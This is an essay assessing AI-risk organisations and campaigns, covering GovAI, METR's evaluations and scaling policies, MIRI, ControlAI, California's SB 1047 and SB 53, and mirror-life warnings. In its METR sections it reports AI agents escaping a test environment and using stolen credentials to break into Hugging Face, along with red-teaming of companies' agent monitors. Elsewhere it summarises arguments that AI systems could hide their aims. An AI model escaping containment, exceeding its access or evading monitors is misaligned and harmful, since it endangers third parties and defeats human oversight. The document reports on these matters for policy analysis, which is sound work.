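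Suppose AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1% a year. On average, that would cause 12,000 more deaths and cost about $100 billion a year. These figures imply that an epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people on average (12,000 divided by the rise of 0.85 percentage points). The cost per death would be about $8.3 million, within the range that American agencies use for the value of a statistical life.

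Six specialists and five forecasters with excellent records reviewed the report. Their central estimates were similar to Righetti's, but they were all very uncertain. The work is useful because a company or regulator can change an assumption it disagrees with and see how the estimate changes. They can also use it to decide how capable a model has to be before it needs extra safeguards.

Other GovAI projects have little to do with catastrophe. In 2025 its researchers compared the cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and helped run a trial of AI tools for legal work, in which productivity rose by 34% to 140% on most tasks. GovAI focuses mainly on threats to security, but its research covered a wider range of topics in 2025 than in earlier years. This breadth may help its main work, since officials may listen more readily to advice on bioterrorism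 from people who have helped them with jobs and trade. But a donor who cares only about existential risk is also paying for some of the other research. FHI took on less relevant work to please academic funders, and an organisation that wants to be useful to governments may feel similar pressure to study whatever worries them that year.

### METR and the company safety policies

METR started as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, an American AI safety nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. It is best known for measuring the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need to do them. METR aims to gather and publish evidence on whether companies are on track to lose control of their AI systems.

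In September 2023 it also proposed what it called responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. It tests its models for signs of these abilities during development, and decides in advance what safeguards each level of danger requires. If a model reaches a level before the safeguards are ready, the company stops training or releasing it until they are. People who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous could still agree on such a plan, because it requires little of companies until the tests find signs of dangerous abilities.

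Anthropic published a policy of this kind the same month and credited METR's team with inspiring its approach. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, other leading companies promised governments they would write their own. METR's *Updates* page lists eight companies with policies by February 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. By December 2025, METR was analysing the policies of twelve companies, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

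GovAI then worked on improving the policies. Its researchers wrote a scheme for grading them, commented on some companies' drafts, and studied how outsiders could check whether a company was keeping to its policy. In November 2024, GovAI and the AI Security Institute held a conference on these policies for about 100 people from companies, universities and nonprofits. California, New York and the EU have since brought in legal requirements on how companies manage these risks.

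Few ideas from this field have had such a well-documented effect on their intended audience. A company with no need to flatter METR credited it with the idea, and many of that company's rivals adopted similar policies. Governments would probably have asked for safety plans after ChatGPT even without METR's work, but the plans might have looked quite different. It is much less clear that the policies have made anyone safer, since each company wrote its own, chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

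### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause whether or not its competitors did. The Next Web reported that critics were still angry in November, when they cited the decision alongside a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

The argument for a change like this is that a company that stops alone may achieve nothing, because its rivals carry on and the danger arrives anyway. Meanwhile, the most careful company loses its place at the front and any influence that came with it. The argument against it is that a promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing hard, so a promise the company can withdraw at that point doesn't protect anybody.

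In 2025, GovAI's researchers had analysed a milder form of the problem, policies that let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them. They had understandable concerns about this approach. If every company's policy has such a clause, one careless release can lower the standard for the whole industry. But a company without the clause may one day have to choose between following its policy and protecting its business.

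Anthropic kept some of what METR had argued for. It published a report on the risks of its models the same month and another in August, and METR reviewed parts of both. The remaining commitments are closer to a duty to test and explain than to a duty to stop. For donors, this shows that companies can adopt advice quickly and drop it just as quickly. METR's idea went from a web page to the leading companies in about two years, but one company's leaders could remove its most demanding part without asking anyone. A legislature can also repeal a law, but it usually has to do so in public and with a vote.

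### How METR gets inside the companies

How much outside evaluators can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With the least access, they can only send it questions and read its answers, as any customer can. With more access they can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, use versions without the usual safeguards, or study its internal workings. Evaluators with too little access or time may miss a dangerous ability and report that the model is safe.

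In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude was not an audit, although people had been talking as if it were. It described the exercises as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". Its staff had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what they found. The companies had not formally agreed to consider the results when deciding whether to release a model.

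The companies had practical reasons to be reluctant to use external evaluators. In a discussion of the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, one person with knowledge of METR's work at Anthropic recalled that it was hard to keep a model running for METR while Anthropic was rebuilding the underlying systems, and that the people responsible for the project kept changing on both sides. This person suggested as a rule that if ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too.

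METR has since gained much more access to AI companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test models they were using internally, read the models' reasoning and look at unpublished evidence. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could deliberately cause harm there, why they might try, and whether anyone would catch them. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI.

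This access comes with conditions. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company and let the companies approve the unpublished evidence that appeared in the public report. A company could therefore keep an embarrassing fact out of the public report, although METR would still know it and could consider it in its overall judgement. METR has also conceded that its methods for reviewing a company's risk report would fail if the company deliberately exploited their weaknesses.

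METR has to keep the companies' secrets from most of its own staff as well. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. This must make it harder for colleagues to check one another's work, which is one of the main purposes of a research institute. But the companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access publicly available models, and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they got nothing sensitive.

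### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate about the incident.

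The next day the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports, including Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), said confidential material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

The three replied on 8 October with an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says they denied mishandling sensitive information and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides in more detail. Korbak said that OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies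 on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the information was or who had received it.

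Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI has secrets it is entitled to protect, and an employee can break a rule with good intentions or without realising it. But OpenAI may also have enforced its rules more strictly against people whose work had become inconvenient. Korbak's account fits either explanation, because it concerns how he spoke to METR, and nobody disputed that he did.

The case matters for METR whichever explanation is true. An evaluator inside a company needs the company to provide models, documents and permission to run tests, but it also relies on staff to mention which records are worth reading, or that a test does not measure what it seems to. If employees think a careless conversation with METR could end their careers, they will say only what their managers have approved. METR would then see mostly what the company wanted it to see, and would have no good way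 of knowing what it had missed.

OpenAI has not shut METR out. METR published its work on OpenAI's monitoring systems on 22 October, two weeks after the letter, although the testing may have taken place before the dismissals. OpenAI also has reasons to keep working with METR. Several competitors give METR access, so people would notice if OpenAI stopped, and a favourable METR report is worth more than anything the company could write about itself. METR therefore has some bargaining power, but only while enough companies take part.

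Companies could remove much of the fear by writing down what their staff may tell an evaluator and who can approve further disclosures. METR could list in each report what it asked for but did not get. Neither step would require anyone to reveal secrets. Regulators could go further and require companies by law to give evaluators access, so that a company could no longer end an investigation by withdrawing its cooperation.

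### Company money and conflicts of interest

Both organisations have tried to prevent AI companies from influencing them with money. GovAI says it does not accept donations from for-profit organisations, or any donation that might compromise its independence or accuracy. Its money comes from philanthropists, and for most of its history the majority came from Open Philanthropy. In 2025 its donors included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

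GovAI's harder problem has been its personal connections with the companies. At the relaunch it had an advisory board of five. Dafoe worked at DeepMind, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on OpenAI's board until late 2023, and Ajeya Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder. Only Toby Ord, then at FHI, had no position at an AI company or at that funder. GovAI's rules require staff and affiliates with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to stay out of the decision concerned, and those with a strong conflict must not offer an opinion either. Such rules work well for a single decision, such as whether to publish a ranking of companies, but less well for the choice of research topics, which someone can influence for years without any particular decision to step back from.

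Dafoe and Cotra left in 2024, when GovAI replaced its advisory board with a formal board of directors. No one on the 2025 board worked for an AI company. Cotra now works at METR.

METR's rule on donations is stricter than GovAI's because it covers individuals as well as organisations. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It previously would accept donations from AI companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their donations came to less than half of its funding. At that time, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The change matters because employees of AI companies often hold shares, and could lose a great deal of money if METR reported that their employer's models were dangerous.

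METR can afford to be strict about its funding. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, six times what GovAI spent in 2025. Its supporters include foundations, individuals in finance and technology, and the AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office to advise on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR argues in *Why donate?* that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. One of its trials found that experienced software developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, a result that a company selling such tools would have been reluctant to fund.

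The companies still give METR a large amount of valuable free access to their models. METR acknowledges this and promises to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Free access is less worrying than cash, because METR cannot pay salaries with it and would need to use the models no matter who paid. But a company that disliked a report could make METR's next one more expensive by withdrawing the free access.

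By contrast, Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as people who do similar jobs in older industries are. Companies pay the accountants who audit them, and donations may not be enough to fund inspections of every AI developer. But auditors answer to professional bodies and courts as well as to their clients, and accounting scandals still happen. AI evaluation has few such protections so far, so METR's reports are easier to trust while donors pay for them. If governments make evaluations compulsory, they could charge companies a fee and choose the evaluators themselves, so that companies would fund the work without picking who judges them.

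## MIRI and ControlAI: from research to campaigning

GovAI and METR depend on the cooperation of AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and ControlAI, a campaign group most active in Britain, do not, because both want governments to ban the superintelligence that the leading companies are trying to build. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. ControlAI has campaigned from the start, while MIRI came to this position after two decades of other work, mostly theoretical research.

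### Why MIRI stopped putting research first

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He soon decided this was wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to pursue aims that are good for people. It spent some years building a community around existential risk. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical theory about how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, and from 2017 on research that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, wrote that this last effort had "largely failed".

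Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, wrote in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute had lost hope of anyone solving alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and when MIRI polled most of its researchers that autumn, their median guess was that AI would match people's general abilities in nine years.

MIRI had also become more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone for their probability of doom, while other senators took notes.

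MIRI therefore set out to persuade the major powers to agree to halt AI development, or at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop it later. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls public communication and policy change its "new top priority".

Bourgon wrote that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan looked worse. The case for campaigning therefore depends on how hopeless the research is. In the comments on the update, one defender of the strategy admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought alignment could be solved in time.

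Another commenter thought it could be. The commenter guessed that only 10 or 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists likewise spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that light supposedly travelled through, until Einstein did without it. This is a fair criticism, because MIRI's failures are weak evidence about what people with different ideas could do. But nobody can plan a breakthrough like Einstein's, and one might come too late if MIRI's researchers are right about the timing.

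Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the change for a different reason, which she gave in a footnote to the update. She accepted that a short campaign for regulation could help, but thought research was what MIRI did best. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from convincing scientists and company leaders than from new laws. The work she wanted is close to what GovAI and METR do.

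### New staff, a book and a draft treaty

MIRI set up new teams for communications and for technical governance, which covers questions such as how countries could check that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model. In 2024 the researchers still doing its mathematical work left to continue it independently. MIRI spent roughly $5 million to $8 million a year both before and after this shift from research to campaigning. According to a summary of an end-of-year update by MIRI (2024), its reserves would last about two years, so it could try campaigning without first winning over new donors.

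In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presents their argument to general readers. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until an AI model does well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they don't know how those numbers produce what it does. The model may therefore acquire aims that worked in training but lead it to behave differently once it has more power. Evolution, for example, selected people for passing on their genes, but people invented contraception. The book then argues, as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did, that such a system would take resources people need to live and that there would be no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which all countries stop developing more powerful AI, with international supervision of large collections of AI chips.

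One objection to the book is that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, test a model and correct its faults. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that engineers can correct only the faults they notice, and a sufficiently capable system could behave well until it no longer had to. Readers who accept the rest of the argument could still doubt the word "everyone" in the title, which rules out partial success or luck.

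The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, so it reached far more people than MIRI's technical papers. Sales do not measure how many readers changed their minds, or whether any of them were in a position to act. Two months later, MIRI's governance researchers published a draft of the treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, tracks advanced chips and restricts some kinds of research. The draft is still research, but it starts from the conclusion that development must stop, so a sceptical official might trust it less.

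### How ControlAI recruits lawmakers

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started approaching British lawmakers in December 2024. About three of its 9 to 15 staff worked on this. They sent cold emails to get meetings, explained the risk of extinction, and asked lawmakers to sign a statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak publicly and to propose changes in the law. ControlAI also gives the public online tools for writing to their representatives. According to ControlAI (2026), more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States have used them to send over 160,000 messages.

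ControlAI reports its progress mainly in counts of people, and these do not all count the same thing.

| Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 200 | January 2026 | Parliamentarians briefed |
| More than 110 | January 2026 | British lawmakers who supported the campaign |
| 279 | March 2026 | Lawmakers briefed |
| Over 90 | March 2026 | Offices in the US Congress briefed |
| 125 | May 2026 | British lawmakers who had signed the statement |
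| More than 70 | September 2026 | MPs and peers who asked the prime minister to back a ban |

Much of the increase in briefings between January and March came from Canada and Germany, where ControlAI had one employee in each country and the combined number of lawmakers briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100. The American figures are less precise because ControlAI's page on its work in the United States counts members of Congress and their staff together. By May 2026, ControlAI had met only 18 members of Congress.

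A briefing shows that a lawmaker gave ControlAI some time. Signing its statement shows more, but how much more depends on the wording. The British statement notes that scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, adds that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. It doesn't mention a ban, and a Labour MP could sign it without disagreeing with the party's manifesto.

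About half of the lawmakers who met ControlAI signed afterwards, not counting those who had already given their support. That is a high rate for such a strange subject, but lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who decline. Some had also been worried for years. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer called for an international ban and traced a lifelong interest in the subject to a book about computers by an Oxford astrophysicist (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI may have given this peer an occasion to speak, but the peer was already concerned.

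### Was the campaign unusually fast?

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum article by lgonza and a co-author, is the fullest assessment of the campaign. It compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and puts it at or near the top for speed. The article discloses that both authors belong to a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on the draft.

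The article says that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but its data support a lower share. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament. The 8.9% figure implies a total of some 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of the two Houses at Westminster alone, so it appears to leave the devolved legislatures out of the total. Counting only the Westminster signatories gives a share of about 6.6%.

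The closest comparison is with Zero Hour, a small group that has campaigned for a climate and nature bill since 2020. Zero Hour won over 246 MPs and peers in five and a half years, or about 45 a year, compared with about 70 a year for ControlAI at Westminster. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year. Only about half of ControlAI's Westminster signatories were MPs, so it was recruiting about 35 MPs a year.

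The article replies that the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, rich and well-connected leaders, and a cause that 61% of the public already supported. ControlAI had none of these. Its campaign was therefore impressively fast for an obscure issue, although it was not the fastest even among the campaigns its allies chose for comparison.

Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law, in 2005. It got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little, but the campaign can be judged by the law that followed. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and it became the Climate Change Act in 2008. Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff, a coalition of over 100 organisations and some 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

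Growth in ControlAI's total may also have slowed. Fortune (2026) reported "more than 125" supporters at the end of July, almost the same as in early May. The figure is rounded, and ControlAI may have turned to other work, but it always intended signatures to lead to further steps.

### Debates, amendments and bills

ControlAI credits its campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Two of its staff spoke at the hearings, as did Bourgon, the Future of Life Institute's Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* describes a later statement by Canadian MPs and senators from several parties, who want Canada to negotiate a ban with international checks.

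Hearings and debates put warnings on the public record, and a minister has to answer them, but they don't require the government to act. ControlAI's attempts to change the law are a harder test of its campaigning.

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill, with ControlAI's help and 11 co-sponsors from three parties. The amendment, printed in full in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would allow ministers to be given powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Ministers could use these powers only if an AI system had caused or contributed to a security failure that threatened catastrophe, such as large-scale loss of life. The minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install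 the necessary equipment and rehearse for a shutdown.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that the amendment could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. That is generous, because the word appears only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to report on every six months. The shutdown powers would apply to any AI system that caused such an emergency. This is better than limiting them to superintelligent systems, because nobody would have to decide during a crisis whether a system qualified.

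The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three amendments that went to a vote, all of which MPs rejected. Sobel's was not among them, and the House passed the bill without a division.

Sobel tried again on 8 September with a bill that ControlAI had drafted. The stated purpose of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in the United Kingdom. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would also monitor and restrict the technologies that lead to superintelligence, create criminal offences with fines or prison, and require ministers to seek a worldwide ban. It defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can get round or disable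 the authorities. Defining it by the danger avoids an argument about intelligence, but a company might not know whether a system was illegal until it had built it.

Over 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, although this request was much more demanding than the original statement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. This is the best evidence that lawmakers' support for ControlAI is more than politeness.

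The government refused. Parliament set 13 November for the next stage, but without ministers' support the bill was likely to fail, as CSER's bill on future generations had. Sobel, the bill's sponsor, seemed to expect this. Writing in PoliticsHome, Sobel concedes that the bill may not bring about an international agreement, but argues that it will force the government to face the danger. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that officials were considering narrower measures on national security. If the government introduces them, ControlAI will have some claim to the credit.

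ControlAI's choice of audience helps explain the gap between its support and its results. Backbenchers and peers are easier to meet than ministers but have much less power over legislation. According to the forum article, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. In the science department, companies outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one.

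Two weeks after Sobel's bill, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented one in the United States. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). ControlAI had said it was working with legislators abroad on similar bans, but this does not establish that it shaped the American bill. Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to get far in a Republican-majority Congress.

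Events may have done more than any campaigner to interest American lawmakers. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) connects the proposals in Congress with fears of losing control of AI after that year's cyber incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But campaigners can prepare for such incidents by having a bill ready and by warning lawmakers beforehand, who may then understand an incident differently. ControlAI could test whether its briefings made a difference by comparing what briefed and unbriefed lawmakers did after the incidents, ideally among lawmakers who had been equally willing to meet.

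### A veto, an expert report and a law in California

California has gone further than Westminster. Its legislature produced two bills on the same subject a year apart, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. The first, SB 1047, had several outside sponsors, which in California are organisations that propose a bill and help promote it. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that had organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

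Both houses passed SB 1047 in August 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, as did prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported it, as did the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected in his veto message that it covered models because of their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, so a smaller but equally dangerous model could escape the rules.

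On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that experts would help the state develop better rules. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so opponents could hardly dismiss the group as a front for the bill's supporters.

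Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders test their models, that the law protect employees who report dangers, and that the state collect reports of serious incidents. It drew on the history of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where companies knew about harms long before the public did. Wiener then rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to include several of these ideas, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

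| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100m to train | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500m |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | The same, for the larger developers |
| Preventing disaster | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No general duty |
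| Shutdown | Be able to turn the model off | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat | $1m per violation |

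The main parts of SB 53 (safety plans, incident reports and protection for employees) were already in the bill that Newsom had vetoed. The experts' report helped separate these from the parts that companies feared most, and gave them the approval of people the governor had chosen. SB 53 is weaker than the report in one respect, since it does not require outside testing.

Someone who favours academics could say that a campaign failed and professors then succeeded. But without SB 1047 there would have been no veto and probably no report. Several other things had also changed between the two bills:

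- SB 53 asked for much less, so companies had less reason to fight it, and Anthropic endorsed it.
- Leading companies were already writing safety plans because of the Seoul summit and the European Union's code of practice, so the law added little to their costs.
- AI models had become more capable, and the experts wrote that the evidence of some serious risks had grown even in the months between their draft and their final report.
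- Congress had considered stopping states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, but Washington had still passed no rules of its own, which gave Newsom a chance to make California the leader.
- Newsom had asked for the report and would have found it awkward to ignore.

The weaker contents are probably the most important difference, because they left out the duty that could have made a company liable for releasing a dangerous model. One case with so many changes cannot show how much the report added, but it suggests that a failed campaign can be worth funding, since the campaigners' bill set the agenda for the experts. A donor who had judged the Center for AI Safety's political work on the day of the veto would have undervalued that work.

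### Credibility and outspokenness

The fight over SB 1047 also shows that campaigning can lead opponents to question researchers' motives. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems, and opponents suggested that Hendrycks stood to profit from the audits in the bill. Hendrycks gave up the shares in the company. People had little reason to look for a financial motive while the center was only publishing papers.

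A commenter on MIRI's strategy raised a different worry. If MIRI told everyone that alignment is extremely hard, and researchers then seemed to make progress in the next few years, the commenter feared that MIRI and its allies would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other warnings about AI. This could happen even if the progress weren't real, as long as most people couldn't tell. The harm could spread to researchers who had never agreed with MIRI, because a minister who hears that "AI safety people" were wrong is unlikely to distinguish between them.

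Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it proves wrong, people should trust it less and trust whoever was right more. A further reply, on MIRI's behalf, agreed and added that MIRI makes other arguments too, but wants to keep this one because it is true and much of MIRI's case rests on it. This is a good defence of honesty, but it is less reassuring about the spread of blame, which MIRI cannot control.

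Campaigners also think that caution carries risks. MIRI writes in its communications strategy that policymakers usually compromise, and it fears that an ordinary compromise would produce rules too weak to prevent extinction. If experts talk to officials only about transparency and testing, officials will reasonably conclude that these measures are enough. ControlAI says it often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risk but leave the meeting as supporters. This suggests that researchers who soften the message for fear of sounding absurd may be misjudging their audience.

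How much people risk by speaking out depends a good deal on who they are. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn freely about AI, and his warnings evidently did not prevent him from winning a Nobel Prize the next year for much earlier work. A doctoral student has no such reputation to rely on. The risk also depends on the employer. METR's reports are useful partly because both companies and their critics can believe them, and METR would find that trust harder to maintain if it also lobbied for a ban.

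Polarisation is a separate danger. If one party adopts a cause, another may oppose it for that reason alone, and the cause then depends on who wins the next election. The Conservative Environment Network, which the forum article also compares, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. ControlAI responds to this danger by recruiting from every party. The roughly 70 signatories of the September letter included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians, from the left-winger John McDonnell to the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith.

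That answer works better in Britain than in the United States, where the most prominent bill came from Sanders and Casar, both on the left. ControlAI describes its American work as strictly non-partisan, but it cannot choose which politicians take up the cause. Republicans who share the concern might find it easier to support a narrower bill sponsored by someone in their own party. Musk supported SB 1047 and Pelosi opposed it, contrary to what their politics would suggest, so in 2024 at least the issue had not yet become partisan.

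## The mirror life warning: a journal paper followed by policy work

The scientists who researched mirror life then took their work to governments themselves, whereas in California one group campaigned for an AI law and another wrote the expert report that revived it. In December 2024, 38 of these scientists published an article in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. They worked in nine countries, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, a California research nonprofit that employed some of them. Several had once hoped to make mirror bacteria but now thought that nobody should.

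### What the authors feared

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. Chemists can already make mirror versions of single molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made of such molecules, and it could reproduce. Evolution cannot reverse every molecule in an organism at once, so a mirror bacterium could only come from a laboratory.

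The immune system recognises germs partly by the shape of their molecules, which would be reversed in mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) concludes that mirror bacteria would probably escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through tiny breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply and kill the host. Natural viruses that attack bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not eat them. Mirror bacteria could therefore persist in the environment and keep infecting new hosts.

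In the worst case the authors describe, mirror bacteria would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They cannot rule this out, though they do not say it is likely. They thought neither deliberately weakened strains nor secure laboratories would be safe enough, because somebody else could later make a strain without the weakness, and accidents happen even in the best laboratories. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could protect every wild species.

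### From a funder's question to a working group

A 1992 letter in *Science*, quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, had already warned that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and that anyone who wanted to make it should think hard first. Few people seem to have taken much notice. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. John Glass of the Venter Institute, who attended, recalls that no immunologist was there. The foundation then gave a team $4 million to work towards mirror cells, according to The Biologist, or $3 million according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

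*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how the warning came about. Open Philanthropy had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt became worried but was not an expert in all the relevant fields. In February 2022 he took the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had made a mistake. Relman could not find one, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he asked. Relman says that "something about it was new to every person".

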